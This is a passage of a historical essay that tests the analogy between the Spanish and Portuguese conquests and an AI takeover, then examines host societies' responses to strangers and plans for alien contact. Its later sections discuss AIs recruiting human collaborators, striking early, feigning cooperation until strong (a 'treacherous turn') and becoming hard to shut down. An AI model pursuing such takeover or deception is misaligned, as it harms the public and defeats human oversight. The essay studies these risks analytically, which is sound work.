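Kokotajlo's reading list is a bigger problem. The first book on it was William Prescott's 1840s history of the conquests of Mexico and Peru. Dyck's review takes its title from Prescott because historians have spent decades trying to escape his influence, especially his focus on bold European leaders who triumph against the odds. When a reader warned Kokotajlo about this, he answered that Prescott at least tried to recount events, while the modern books recommended to him argued for a thesis. But a narrative can also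 imply a thesis through what it omits, and Prescott tended to omit the native leaders' independent aims.

The order of events in Mexico partly supports each side. Cortés captured Moctezuma and ruled through him before smallpox arrived, so disease can't explain that early success. The Mexica then drove him out of Tenochtitlan, and he retook the city only after smallpox had killed Moctezuma's successor and many of its defenders. The epidemic also killed leaders among Cortés's allies. Kokotajlo suspected that the Black Death had killed a comparable share of Europeans without allowing small bands of outsiders to seize their kingdoms. If so, an epidemic isn't enough for a takeover, although smallpox could still have been necessary for the one in Mexico.

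### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo considered whether he had cherry-picked his cases and concluded that he had not. He had never heard of Afonso when he began the essay. He predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be similar stories from the same period, looked for them, and found Afonso's. He also claimed that the conquistadors had few failures to set against their successes, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and there was only one Indian Ocean. When asked about failures after his talk, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and starved.

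He was right to make a prediction, but he searched for successful conquests and could have found failed ones just as easily. In 1517, two years before Cortés's expedition, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba took about 110 men to Yucatán. Maya warriors killed dozens of them and wounded nearly all the rest, and Córdoba died of his wounds in Cuba. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, who had commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico, eight years later.

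Hernando de Soto's failure is the hardest to reconcile with Kokotajlo's theory that unsuccessful conquests failed for lack of experience. De Soto had been with Pizarro at the capture of Atahualpa. In 1539 he landed in Florida with about 600 men and over 200 horses, and, like Pizarro, he took local chiefs hostage as he went. He died by the Mississippi in 1542 without conquering anything, and about half of his men survived.

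Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513. He attacked with well over 1,000 Portuguese and several hundred Indian soldiers, but the scaling ladders broke under the men's weight and the defenders drove them off.

Kokotajlo could fairly say that Narváez and de Soto failed because they found no empire to take, but that doesn't explain Córdoba's defeat or the failed attack on Aden, where the locals won the battle. It also changes the conclusion, because empires seem to have been unusually easy to take over. They had a ruler to capture, officials and tribute-payers who were used to obeying, and subjects who wanted revenge. Peoples without a single centre held out much longer. The Spanish didn't conquer the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697. In Chile, the Mapuche took up horses, drove the Spanish out of their southern towns after 1598, and kept their independence until the Chilean army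 occupied their land in the second half of the 19th century.

Some failures also ended further attempts. The New York Review of Books describes how Paquiquineo, a convert who had taken the name Don Luis de Velasco, led a revolt that killed all but one of the Europeans at a Spanish mission on the eastern seaboard of North America. Philip II then cancelled all further exploration of that coast.

Adding four defeats (those of Córdoba, Narváez and de Soto, and the one at Aden) to Kokotajlo's three successes lowers the estimate under Laplace's rule from 0.8 to 4/9, or 0.44. Those four cases are as handpicked as his three, so neither estimate is very reliable. The defeats are consistent with the claim that small forces occasionally win, but they undermine the fifth premise, because luck would produce a few striking successes among many attempts.

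### How large the advantage was

Scholars have disputed the premise that the conquerors had a modest technical lead. The political scientist J. C. Sharman thinks Europeans had almost no military advantage outside Europe before the Industrial Revolution, while the historian Camilla Townsend thinks the Spanish had an enormous technical advantage over the Aztecs.

Sharman disputes the "military revolution" thesis. According to the thesis, as summarised in Kinkel's (2019) review of Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak*, guns and new fortresses forced European rulers to build larger and better-trained armies between 1450 and 1750, and then bureaucracies to manage them, which let Europeans conquer everyone else. In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman objects that overseas expeditions such as Cortés's had no large, drilled armies or bureaucracies. He attributes European expansion to local allies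 and, above all, to the Europeans' deference to powerful non-Western states.

Restall's account of the weapons supports this. His *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, excerpted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), explains that cannons were few and hard to move without roads, that handguns needed a tripod, and that the powder was often too damp to fire.

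If Sharman is right about weapons, Kokotajlo's conclusion is stronger, since conquerors would need even less of an advantage than he supposes. Kokotajlo makes the same point about his theory of superior cunning. But Sharman's emphasis on deference weakens the first premise, because Afonso's campaign was hardly a takeover if the Portuguese held ports only because the great land empires of Asia tolerated them.

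StrategyPage criticizes Sharman for not properly explaining how the British built a large territorial empire in India during the 18th century. The New York Journal of Books review of *Empires of the Weak* contrasts it with an earlier book by the scholar Hoffman, who argues that gunpowder and its use on warships often gave Europeans an advantage in Asia.

In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), Townsend counts ships, navigation tools, horses and printing presses as technology, as well as weapons, and calls the Spanish lead large enough to ensure victory. Writing about her book *Fifth Sun*, which relies on sources in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, Townsend (2019) traces this lead to farming. People in the Old World had farmed full time for about ten thousand years, and people in the New World for perhaps three thousand. She says the meeting was almost as if Renaissance Europe had come up against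 the ancient Sumerians, but insists that the lead had nothing to do with intelligence. Kokotajlo, by contrast, thinks the Aztecs and the Spanish were "pretty similar" on paper.

Townsend's view, if correct, would weaken Kokotajlo's argument more than Sharman's would. If the Spaniards' technological lead was thousands of years, the conquest of Mexico shows only that a small group with a huge advantage can win, which the people Kokotajlo was answering already believed. His best evidence against Townsend is how often the Spaniards nearly lost. Many of them also gave up metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The two claims are partly compatible, because a society can be far ahead in ships and metalworking while the few hundred people it sends abroad are only somewhat better equipped than the people they fight. It is unclear which of these gaps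 corresponds to an AI's advantage over us.

### Rival conquerors

The economist James Miller draws a more hopeful lesson from Cortés. He thinks the Aztecs could have beaten Cortés if events had gone slightly differently, although they had no chance in the long run against determined colonisation. Cortés would have been safer waiting for more men, but then another Spaniard might have conquered Mexico first. A group of AIs that expected stronger AIs to appear soon would face the same choice. It might attack before it was ready, and people might defeat it.

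A group that strikes early also needs more help, so Miller expects the first would-be conquerors to look for human collaborators. They might use terror to recruit them, as Cortés did, while an AI that could easily overpower everyone would have no reason to. Miller thinks that AIs that need collaborators might also keep their promises, because a reputation for honesty attracts more allies. He says that the Spanish gave their allies substantial long-term benefits, while Kokotajlo says that the Spanish betrayed them. The Tlaxcalans' experience gives some support to both views, since they kept a favoured status under Spanish rule but still became subjects.

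Cortés fits Miller's account well. He defied his governor, and a rival force did arrive within about a year. The account applies to AI only if developers have failed to give the AIs acceptable goals, several AIs have competing aims, some of them expect to lose ground, and none has leapt far ahead of the rest. Miller states most of these conditions himself. He says less about what happens after people win. The Aztecs drove Cortés out in 1520, and he was back within a year. Spain lost interest in the eastern seaboard after a single revolt, but it had seen no gold there. The rewards of controlling a world economy would keep attracting new attempts at takeover.

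### A newcomer made by its hosts

Kokotajlo's argument has mixed results on the five checks. It does well as a claim about possibility, because he was opposing a general rule about conquest, and one good counterexample is enough to refute a general rule. Mexico is a good counterexample if the rule is that a conqueror must bring superior strength with it. But he has since gone further, saying he is fairly convinced an AI could take over the world if it exceeded our best minds by as much as they exceed the average person. The conquests can't show that, since they were regional and involved only people. No empire has ever covered the world, partly because large ones are hard to hold together over long distances, though copies of one AI might find this easier.

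The history is accurate enough to support the modest claim that such takeovers can happen, but the choice of cases makes it impossible to estimate how likely they are. Of the causes of the conquests, alliance with local factions carries over best to AI, because it requires only that people disagree and that the newcomer has something to offer. Disease carries over only if someone engineers it. Experience of conquest is a doubtful fit, since no AI has any, and Kokotajlo merely suggests that greater intelligence might serve instead. Cortés was also handicapped by knowing almost nothing about Mexico, but an AI model may not have this handicap because it learns from an enormous amount of human writing.

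The most important difference between the conquistadors and AI systems is that people build, copy and run AI systems. Cortés arrived by sea with his own weapons and plans, and the Aztecs could neither examine him in advance nor change his mind. A developer can test a model thousands of times before release, retrain it, limit what it can access and shut it down.

An AI would have some advantages over the conquistadors. Cortés needed months to get reinforcements, but a company can run as many copies of a model as it has hardware for. People might already have put those copies to work inside banks, ministries and armies, so the AI wouldn't have to force its way in. Switching it off could be disruptive by then, and the people who profited from it might resist. It is also possible that the AI would keep obeying the company that owned it, and that the company would be the conqueror.

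Conquest by strangers may therefore be the wrong analogy. The Mamluks were enslaved soldiers whom the sultans of Egypt bought as boys, trained and armed. In 1250 they killed the sultan and took over the country. Like AI systems, and unlike the conquistadors, they were trained by the society they served. Their case also suggests a different warning, because the sultans knew the Mamluks well, depended on them, and could have disarmed them until shortly before the coup.

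## How societies responded to powerful strangers

Kokotajlo looked at the conquests from the newcomers' side to learn what a small force could achieve. To predict how people would react to AGI, it is more useful to ask what the host societies had heard beforehand, how long they had to decide and what they then did.

Newcomers wrote most of the accounts of how host societies responded to them, often to justify themselves. The hosts' accounts that survive were usually written down decades later, by people who knew how things had turned out. The best-documented cases are also the famous ones, so they can show which responses are possible but not how common each is.

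Kokotajlo brought Mexico and Peru into the debate about AI. Scholars studied the other four cases in the table as history and anthropology, so any implications for AGI are inferences they didn't make themselves.

| Case | Known beforehand | Time to decide | What people did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–1521 | Spanish ships off the coast from 1517 | Two years from the first sighting, then over six months between Cortés's landing and his arrival in the capital | Watched him, offered tribute, let him into the capital, then revolted | Tenochtitlan fell in 1521 |
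| Peru, 1532 | Pizarro's landing of 1527 and perhaps earlier rumours | Five years from that landing, but one day at Cajamarca | Sent an envoy and agreed to a meeting | Atahualpa's capture and execution, a revolt in 1536, resistance until 1572 |
| Hawaii, 1778–1779 | Probably iron from driftwood, but nothing about Europeans | Hours at first, then ten months between visits | Traded, held ceremonies for Cook, killed him when he tried to take the king hostage | An independent kingdom until 1893 |
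| New Guinea highlands, 1930s | Almost nothing | Hours or days | Spied on the strangers, traded, sometimes attacked | Australian rule, then independence in 1975 |
| China, 1793–1842 | Long experience of trade with Europeans | 46 years from Macartney's embassy to war | Refused his requests, later suppressed the opium trade | Defeat, the loss of Hong Kong and five open ports |
| Japan, 1853–1868 | Dutch warnings and the news of China's defeat | Seven months between Perry's visits | Consulted the lords, signed a treaty, bought Western arms, attacked foreigners | The shogun's government fell in 1868 |

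### Moctezuma's scouts

*Burying the White Gods* describes Moctezuma as an experienced ruler who gathered information about the Spaniards, whereas the popular version of the conquest has him freezing at the news of them. After the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517, he posted lookouts along the coast. When Cortés landed, court painters went to record the number of men, boats and horses, which the Mexica called "deer". Messengers followed the Spaniards inland, some reaching the palace as others left it. By the time Cortés arrived, Moctezuma had heard so many reports of Cortés's sermon about Christianity that he asked him not to repeat it.

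Moctezuma could count the Spaniards, but he couldn't find out where they came from or how many more there were. He had priests and sages search their books, and they found nothing. Only one man offered anything useful. He guessed that the first explorers had come to scout a route and that others would follow. Europeans were much better informed about the Mexica. In July 1520, more than a year before Tenochtitlan fell, the German artist Albrecht Dürer admired Mexica goldwork at an exhibition in Brussels.

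Moctezuma offered the Spaniards yearly tribute if they would turn back, and he apparently tried at least twice to have them killed on the road. Then he let them into his capital. Townsend thinks he had learned that the Spaniards won battles in open country, and that he could not risk a long battle outside the city. The towns of the valley tolerated Mexica rule in exchange for peace, and heavy losses against a few hundred strangers would have shown them that the Mexica could no longer provide it. Townsend infers his reasons from his actions, since no reliable record of his thoughts survives, but her explanation fits those actions much better than paralysis does.

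She also doubts that Cortés seized Moctezuma within days of arriving and ruled through him for months. That story comes mainly from Cortés, who had a legal reason to claim that the Mexica had submitted and then rebelled, because his king could annex only lands that submitted willingly or lost a just war. The historian Francis Brooks pointed out that Cortés sent nobody word of the capture for months, and that his letter describes Moctezuma as a prisoner in some places and in control in others. Townsend dates the arrest to about April 1520, when the rival Spanish force landed. If she is right, the Spaniards' most impressive success before the smallpox epidemic mostly didn't happen, and Kokotajlo has less evidence that they could have won without disease.

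### Strangers taken for gods

Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's chaplain, was among the first to claim in print that the Mexicans thought the Spaniards were gods. He published his account in 1552 and had never been to the Americas. Cortés himself made no such claim in his letters, although he seldom played down his achievements.

The fuller legend holds that the god Quetzalcoatl had promised to return from the east in the year Cortés landed. According to Townsend, its parts first appeared together in the 1560s in the Florentine Codex, an account of Aztec life that the friar Bernardo de Sahagún compiled with indigenous students. The codex's account is inconsistent, because in it people also take an earlier explorer for Quetzalcoatl in 1518, the year before Cortés landed. Cholula, the only city in the empire where Quetzalcoatl was a leading god, was also the only one to mount a concerted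 attack on Cortés as he marched inland.

Sahagún's students had a motive for telling the story, since they were the sons and grandsons of the capital's priests and nobles, the class that was supposed to have seen the disaster coming. Saying that a prophecy had paralysed everyone made their families look better than saying they had simply been ignorant. Stories of omens in Peru also date from after the event. PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* retells several from later historians, including one in which three dwarfs came as a sign of the Inca's death. According to the New York Review of Books, Restall uses the word "mythistory" for European accounts of the conquest, which draw on the historical record but shape it for political gain.

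The story that the Spaniards were taken for gods has a factual core, since many people in Mexico called them *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". But the word could also mean a demon, or a person who played a god in a ceremony. Cortés once sent a lame, scarred, one-eyed musketeer named Heredia into the forest with some local allies, who told nearby towns that they were bringing a *teotl* to kill the Aztecs. The allies seem to have meant a frightening sorcerer. Moctezuma sent medicine men against the Spaniards, which would have made little sense if he thought they were gods, because medicine men fought human enemies.

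People in Mexico identified strangers by their city or rank, and the Spaniards had neither, so people used an existing word for them. Similarly, people who called an AGI an oracle or a demon might only be using the closest word they had, and a historian who took the word literally would misjudge what they believed.

Anthropologists have argued over the same problem in the case of Hawaii. James Cook, a British naval captain, reached Kauai in January 1778 and traded iron for food. He returned to the islands that November, and in January 1779 he anchored at Kealakekua Bay during the Makahiki, a festival season sacred to the god Lono. Priests led him through ceremonies at a temple and called him Lono. He sailed in early February, but a damaged mast soon forced him back, and the Hawaiians received him much less warmly. When someone took one of his boats, Cook went ashore to take the king, Kalaniʻōpuʻu,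 hostage for its return. Taking a ruler hostage had worked for Cortés and Pizarro, but a crowd killed Cook and four marines on the beach.

Marshall Sahlins argued in *Islands of History* (1985) that the Hawaiians saw Cook as a form of the god Lono, because he arrived in the right season and sailed around the island in the right direction. In Sahlins's view, Cook's return out of season upset the ritual order, which helps explain why they killed him. Gananath Obeyesekere replied in *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992) that the godlike white man was a European myth. He argued that the Hawaiians treated Cook as a great chief, gave him Lono's name as a title, hoped for his help in a war against Maui, and deified him only after his death. Sahlins answered in a 1995 book, accusing Obeyesekere of denying the Hawaiians ideas of their own by attributing to them the common sense of a modern European.

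Obeyesekere was right to distrust accounts that flatter their authors, but Sahlins made a fair point that people can be rational and still hold religious beliefs that outsiders find strange. Their dispute matters less for predicting behaviour than its bitterness suggests, because even if the Hawaiians did see Cook as Lono, as Sahlins argued, they didn't obey him when he tried to take their king.

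The best evidence about first impressions comes from New Guinea, because some of the people who formed them lived long enough to be interviewed. In 1930 the Australian gold prospector Michael Leahy began exploring the island's highlands. About a million people lived there, though outsiders had thought the area was nearly empty. Half a century later, Bob Connolly and Robin Anderson interviewed highlanders who remembered his expeditions, for the 1983 film *First Contact* and a book of the same name. Many said they had taken the pale strangers for spirits of the dead. To check, one man hid and watched where the strangers went to relieve themselves, and the people who inspected the spot decided that the strangers were human.

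This sequence is believable, though memories can change a good deal in fifty years. The highlanders started with the closest explanation they had, then looked for evidence and revised it. They also traded food and labour for the valuable shells that the prospectors flew in. They continued to fear the strangers' rifles, which killed a number of people, regardless of who they thought the strangers were.

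### The ships that nobody saw

In a different story, some people couldn't see European ships because nothing in their experience had prepared them to. In the 2004 film *What the Bleep Do We Know!?*, the ships are Columbus's, and a shaman gradually learns to see them and teaches the others. The story probably comes from the botanist Joseph Banks's account of arriving with Cook at Botany Bay, Australia, on 28 April 1770.

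Four men were fishing from canoes as the *Endeavour* passed within a quarter of a mile. Banks wrote in his journal that they "scarce lifted their eyes from their employment". He was "almost inclind to think" that they had neither seen nor heard the ship, because they were busy and the surf was loud. Even taken alone, this passage describes distraction rather than an inability to perceive ships.

The rest of the day's entry rules out the legend. That morning about ten people left their fire and climbed a small hill from which they could watch the ship. Others stood on the rocks and waved weapons at it. An old woman often looked at the ship, though Banks thought she showed neither surprise nor concern. When 30 or 40 men from the ship tried to land that afternoon, two local men with spears shouted at them to leave. The two men kept resisting after a warning shot and retreated only after the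 British had fired small shot at them several times.

When Cook landed in April 1770, the British left beads, ribbons and cloth in a house where children were hiding, and Banks found all of it still there the next morning. Cook wrote in his journal that two days after the landing an officer offered presents to a group of men without success, because all they seemed to want was for the British to go. *The eight days*, an account of Cook's stay, says that the local people saw the ship but couldn't understand what it was, which is much more plausible than the idea that they couldn't see it.

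Observers could easily repeat Banks's mistake with AGI. He assumed from the fishermen's behaviour that the community would take little notice of a landing, and admitted in the same entry that he had been wrong. People who keep working after an announcement about AI may have noticed it and seen no reason to stop.

### Atahualpa at Cajamarca

Atahualpa knew less about the Spaniards than Moctezuma did. Diamond (1997), in *The Conquest of the Incas*, an excerpt from *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, says that the Inca seem to have known nothing about them until Pizarro landed on their coast in 1527, although the Spaniards had been in Panama since 1510. The textbook excerpt *The Fall of the Incas* says that Atahualpa's father, Huayna Capac, heard of foreigners to the north before he died and expected them to come south. If so, news had travelled further than Diamond thinks, but stories of a dying king's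 foresight are as suspect as the omens. On Diamond's account, Atahualpa knew almost nothing about the conquests to the north, so he probably didn't know how Cortés had treated Moctezuma twelve years earlier.

Atahualpa sent an envoy, who spent two days with Pizarro's men on their way inland, when they were at their most disorganised. The envoy reported that they weren't fighters and that he could tie them all up if he had 200 men. According to the encyclopedia article *Battle of Cajamarca*, spies had also told Atahualpa that the strangers weren't gods, and he planned to take a few of them into his own service. He was right that they were human, but he badly underestimated what they could do.

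Covey (2019), in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, argues that the Spaniards betrayed negotiations there, whereas Diamond and many others describe a battle. On 15 November 1532, Spanish horsemen brought gifts to Atahualpa's camp and offered him Pizarro's help in fighting his enemies. Atahualpa gave them maize beer, a sign in Inca custom that they had become his subjects, and agreed to meet Pizarro the next day. Meanwhile, the other Spaniards were hiding guns and horses around the town square. They were so frightened of an Inca attack that one witness remembered men wetting themselves.

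Atahualpa came to the square on a litter, with unarmed bodyguards who sang as they cleared stones and grass from his path. Herring (2015), in *Art and Vision in the Inca Empire*, cites Spanish estimates of at least 40,000 soldiers in the Inca camp, but most stayed behind. He puts the retinue in the square at up to 6,000 people. The Spaniards killed nearly all of them and took Atahualpa alive. Seven of Pizarro's men left reports, written over a span of forty years, and Herring warns that they disagree on facts as basic as who was responsible for the violence.

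Diamond's immediate explanation is that Atahualpa had very little information and no reason to expect an unprovoked attack. He traces this to differences in literacy. The Inca had no writing, while the Spaniards could read about distant peoples and several thousand years of European history. Diamond acknowledges that Pizarro couldn't read, but Pizarro belonged to a literate tradition and modelled his ambush on what Cortés had done.

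The immediate explanation is convincing, but literacy seems to have had little to do with the trap. Cortés had succeeded recently, while Pizarro was living in the Spanish Americas, so Pizarro could have heard about it from people who were there. Herring describes luring a leader into close quarters as a trick that European slavers and bush fighters had used in the Americas for decades. Covey adds that Spaniards knew from ballads about capturing nobles for ransom, and that Spanish forces had captured the king of France in 1525.

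Writing did not protect the people who had it either. The Mexica kept and consulted books, but Cortés still took their ruler captive. Atahualpa was familiar with treachery, since his captains had just fought a civil war and captured his brother, whom they would soon murder. He walked into the square because the Spaniards had apparently accepted his authority the day before.

Diamond's claim about writing is more convincing on a larger scale. Townsend thinks that printing gave Europeans a picture of the whole world that no one in Mexico could match, and this helps to explain why Spaniards were looking for Atahualpa while he wasn't looking for their king. But at Cajamarca he lacked one piece of recent news that a traveller from Mexico could have told him in person, so regular contact between Mexico and Peru would have helped him more than an alphabet.

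### China and Japan, with warning

China and Japan had far more warning. The common view that China refused to learn and Japan learned just in time is not quite right about either country.

In 1793 the British envoy George Macartney asked the Qianlong emperor for more trading ports, a small island for British merchants and a permanent embassy in Beijing. The emperor refused. His reply to George III, which said that China had no need of British manufactures, became the standard example of a ruler too proud to recognise a foreign threat. In 2017 the historian Henrietta Harrison traced much of this reputation to the early twentieth century, when Chinese scholars chose which documents about the embassy to publish. Other documents show that the emperor took Britain seriously as a military threat and ordered officials to strengthen the coastal defences, and that the letter's proud tone was partly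 a way of refusing Macartney's requests.

Qing officials made much less use of the following decades. When the emperor sent Lin Zexu to Canton in 1839 to end the opium trade, Lin had foreign newspapers translated, which was unusual for an official of his rank. But he also assured the emperor that British soldiers wrapped their legs too tightly to fight well on land. After war broke out, some commanders disguised their defeats, so the emperor was making decisions based on false reports. In 1841 Yishan, the emperor's cousin, paid the British six million dollars to spare Canton, then reported that they had begged to be allowed to trade. Under the treaty of 1842, China gave up Hong Kong and opened five ports.

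A better Chinese response to Macartney's embassy in 1793 might not have been enough, because Britain kept getting stronger. The iron steamship, which did so much damage on Chinese rivers in the 1840s, had no equivalent in 1793. Even if officials had measured British power carefully then, they would have had to measure it again every few years, as people who assess AI models do now.

Japan was slow to learn from China's defeat. In 1844 the Dutch king, whose merchants were the only Europeans allowed to trade with Japan, wrote to warn the shogun, Japan's military ruler, that Japan could be next. The shogunate thanked the king warmly at the end of its reply, which is translated in *Meiji Japan Through Contemporary Sources*, but kept its policy of isolation. When the Dutch warned in 1852 that an American squadron was coming, officials told only a few people and prepared very little.

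Commodore Matthew Perry arrived on 8 July 1853 with four ships and a letter from President Fillmore. The letter asked for trade, coal and good treatment for shipwrecked sailors. Perry threatened to sail on towards the palace in Edo, now Tokyo, if nobody of sufficient rank would accept it. American Heritage's *First Encounter* calls this a bluff, because he could have bombarded the city but was hopelessly outnumbered on land. It worked. He handed over the letter and left, having warned that he might be back in the spring with a much larger force. (Another letter, which tells the Japanese to raise a white flag once they have had enough of fighting, also appears in the collection, but historians dispute whether it is genuine.)

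On 5 August the shogunate sent translations of the American letters to its officials and the daimyo, the lords of Japan's domains, and asked for their opinions, promising to excuse even unwelcome ones. It didn't normally consult most of the lords on foreign affairs. Two of the replies show how widely the advice differed and where it overlapped.

Tokugawa Nariaki, lord of Mito, gave ten arguments against peace. He pointed to the Opium War as proof that foreigners begin with trade and end with unreasonable demands. He suggested that warriors board an American ship, pretend to be enjoying the conversation, and stab the captain. But he also wanted to order warships and guns from the Dutch, and he privately admitted that fighting would be difficult. He thought the government should announce that it would expel the foreigners and keep any thought of peace secret, because people would prepare for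 war only if they expected it.

Ii Naosuke, lord of Hikone, wanted to avoid war for the time being. He argued that Japan had no warships that could resist an invasion, so it should trade through the Dutch and build ships that looked like merchant ships but were used to train sailors for a navy. Once it was strong enough, it could restrict trade again. Both lords wanted to copy Western weapons and disagreed mainly over whether to bargain while doing so.

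Nariaki also gave the strongest reasons to doubt that Japan was a model of preparation. He recalled that in 1842 the government had put off driving foreign ships away, apparently to gain time to arm. He said that more than a decade later the lords' arms were no better, and that once Perry had left, people dispersed the weapons they had hurriedly collected. He compared them to a man who ignores a fire on his own porch.

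According to *The Black Ships Shock*, crowds of ordinary people came to look at the fleet, and one man in the shipping trade compared it to "castles floating in the ocean". When Perry returned in February 1854, villagers near Yokohama carried their belongings inland in case the talks failed, but by April they were sorry to see the sailors leave. Publishers in Edo printed dozens of illustrated news sheets, in runs of about 1,000 copies each. The sheets became more accurate as the visit went on, and their coverage moved from guns and troop movements to the menu at the treaty banquet. Perry set up a model steam railway, and a grinning official rode on the roof of a carriage.

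The two countries signed a treaty on 31 March 1854 without fighting. Violence came later, much of it between Japanese. In 1858 Ii, by then the head of the government, approved a wider trade treaty without the emperor's consent and punished his opponents, including Nariaki. Samurai, most of them from Mito, assassinated Ii in 1860. The domains of Satsuma and Chōshū fought the Western navies and lost. They then bought Western arms and overthrew the shogunate in 1868 in the emperor's name. They had risen under the slogan of expelling the barbarians, but once in power they quickly imported Western law, industry and military training.

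Japan's great advantage was that it faced the Western powers after China, a stronger country, and could see what had happened there. Japanese printers also reissued a Chinese survey of the Western countries, based partly on Lin's translations, that had found few readers in China. But the two countries differed in size and political structure, and China was fighting an enormous civil war in the 1850s, so comparing them can't show that consultation or openness caused the different outcomes. The consultation may even have helped bring down the shogunate by showing that it had no plan.

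### Which responses would carry over to AGI

Almost every society began by investigating the strangers, and people would probably begin the same way with AGI, because they would need to know what it can do. They could examine an AI system much more closely than Moctezuma could examine the Spaniards, if its owner let them. But even with two full days among Pizarro's men, the Inca envoy misjudged them because he never saw them fight. Testers can similarly misjudge a model if they try it without its best tools, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed.

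Bargaining works only if the other side wants something limited and keeps its word. The Inca filled a large room with gold for Atahualpa's ransom, and the Spaniards executed him anyway. Perry wanted coal and open ports, and left when he had a treaty. With AGI, governments would at first bargain with the company or state that owned the system, whose aims are fairly familiar. Bargaining with the system itself would be harder, because it might cooperate while it is weak and stop once it is strong enough to get its way, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". Pizarro's offer to serve Atahualpa at Cajamarca, made while his men were hiding the guns, is a human example, but it doesn't show that an AI would attempt the same.

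Local rivalries shaped the response in Hawaii, as they had in Mexico and Peru. The chief Kamehameha, who had been at Kealakekua Bay when Cook died, later used foreign guns and two British advisers to defeat his rivals and unite the islands. In Peru, Atahualpa was interested in what the Spaniards could do for him. If AGI arrived, competing governments and companies would each worry about a rival getting it first.

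Societies need time and materials to imitate a stronger power. The Mexica captured crossbowmen and apparently tried to learn from them, but the shots went astray. They sank a captured cannon in the lake because they had neither the ammunition nor the skill to use it. Japan had fifteen years and could buy ships from the Dutch. A country without its own AGI would be closer to the Mexica if it couldn't get advanced chips, and closer to Japan if it could buy them or copy a finished model. A sudden arrival would make imitation harder because the leader might be far ahead before anyone else built a copy.

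Denial is rarer in these cases than legend suggests. The Botany Bay fishermen saw the ship, and the Qianlong emperor prepared for an attack. The clearest real examples are officials such as Yishan, who gained by hiding bad news, and Japanese lords who put their weapons away once the danger was out of sight. With AGI, a manager might similarly play down an alarming test result, or a legislature might lose interest after a few quiet months.

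Revolt usually came late, and after a particular provocation. The Mexica lived beside the Spaniards for about half a year and rose after the massacre at the festival. Manco Inca cooperated with the Spaniards for more than two years before he besieged them in Cuzco. Assassins killed Ii, the Japanese minister who had made terms with the foreigners, nearly seven years after Perry's first visit. That visit had drawn crowds of sightseers, so the first summer's reaction was a poor guide to what followed. If AGI followed the same pattern, opinion polls from the week of the announcement would be of little use in predicting a later backlash. That backlash might fall on the politicians who had accepted the technology as much as on the companies that built it.

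## Plans for contact with extraterrestrials

Contact with extraterrestrials has never happened, so researchers who plan for it have less evidence than historians of Mexico or Japan. But their work, which began more than sixty years ago, is the longest-running attempt to predict how people would react to an intelligence superior to their own. Much of their evidence comes from the same colonial encounters that writers on AI use. They also draw on a few false alarms and some experiments, and they have long disagreed about whether history helps at all.

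### The Brookings study

In November 1959, NASA hired the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, to plan research on how space activities would affect society. Donald Michael, a social psychologist, led the study. His team held a two-day meeting every month and interviewed over 200 people. Their 186-page report mostly covered satellites, weather forecasts and the space industry, with about two pages on alien life.

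In *Summary of Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities*, Michael, Baranson and colleagues (1960) thought that any discovery of intelligent aliens within twenty years would probably come from radio signals from another solar system. They called the effects on attitudes and values unpredictable, and expected them to differ profoundly between cultures and between groups in the same society. They briefly cited history, writing that some societies that were sure of their place in the universe had "disintegrated" when they met a superior society, while others had survived but changed.

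They gave no examples or number of cases there, so the sentence supports at most the claim that such a collapse can happen. The New York Times nevertheless ran a headline that December saying Earth's civilisation might topple if it faced superior beings.

In the full report, Michael's team described the cause a little differently, saying that societies fell apart after having to deal with unfamiliar peoples who had different ideas and ways of life, whether or not those peoples were superior. The difference matters because a radio signal could carry ideas but not soldiers or smallpox. Tenochtitlan fell to a siege during an epidemic, so its fall is not evidence that merely learning of a more advanced society can destroy one. Hawaii is a better example. In 1819, four decades after Cook's visit and before any missionaries arrived, its rulers abolished the system of sacred prohibitions that had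 governed daily life. By then, islanders had watched foreigners break the rules for years without punishment from the gods. But the kingdom survived, so Hawaii belongs with the societies that changed rather than those that fell apart.

Brookings' *Communications, Technology, and Extraterrestrial Life* recommended that researchers keep measuring what people thought and felt about the possibility of alien life, and that they study how peoples and their leaders had behaved when faced with dramatic and unfamiliar events. The second line of research was partly meant to help leaders decide how to share news of alien life, or whether to withhold it.

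According to daviddarling.info, the team suggested studying the 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, among other events. The play was famous for making Americans flee from imaginary Martians, but historians now think newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic. An official who kept a discovery secret because of the press accounts would have had a bad reason for doing so.

Michael's team also considered calmer reactions. The news might unite people on Earth, or it might become "simply one of the facts of life", since an exchange of messages with another star would take years or centuries. They also reported speculation that scientists and engineers might take the discovery of superior beings hardest, because their professions are the most closely tied to mastering nature. This may apply better to AGI than to aliens, because an AGI could take over scientists' work, whereas a distant civilisation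 would only show them that someone else had got further.

### A false alarm in 1965

In April 1965, newspapers around the world briefly reported the discovery of extraterrestrials. The Soviet astronomer Gennady Sholomitsky had found that a radio source called CTA 102 varied in strength by about 30% within a few months, which was very hard to explain. *The Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (Kellermann, 2023) describes how a reporter from TASS, the Soviet news agency, overheard two other astronomers speculating that the source might be an alien civilisation. TASS put out the story, and the two astronomers held a press conference, where one of them, Nikolai Kardashev, played along when journalists pressed him. Within two days of the overheard conversation, *Pravda* had reported that extraterrestrials were signalling to Earth, and the *New York Times* had run two front-page stories and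 an editorial.

CTA 102 turned out to be a quasar, the very bright centre of a distant galaxy. Kellermann records heavy press interest but no panic, and two years later the rock band the Byrds released a cheerful song about it. This is weak evidence of how people would react to confirmed news, because other scientists doubted the claim from the start, including Kellermann, who told a local reporter so while working in Sydney. The episode is better evidence of how quickly an unchecked claim can spread when the experts closest to it enjoy the attention. Something similar could easily happen with AGI, since a company might have commercial reasons not to deny a rumour that it had built one.

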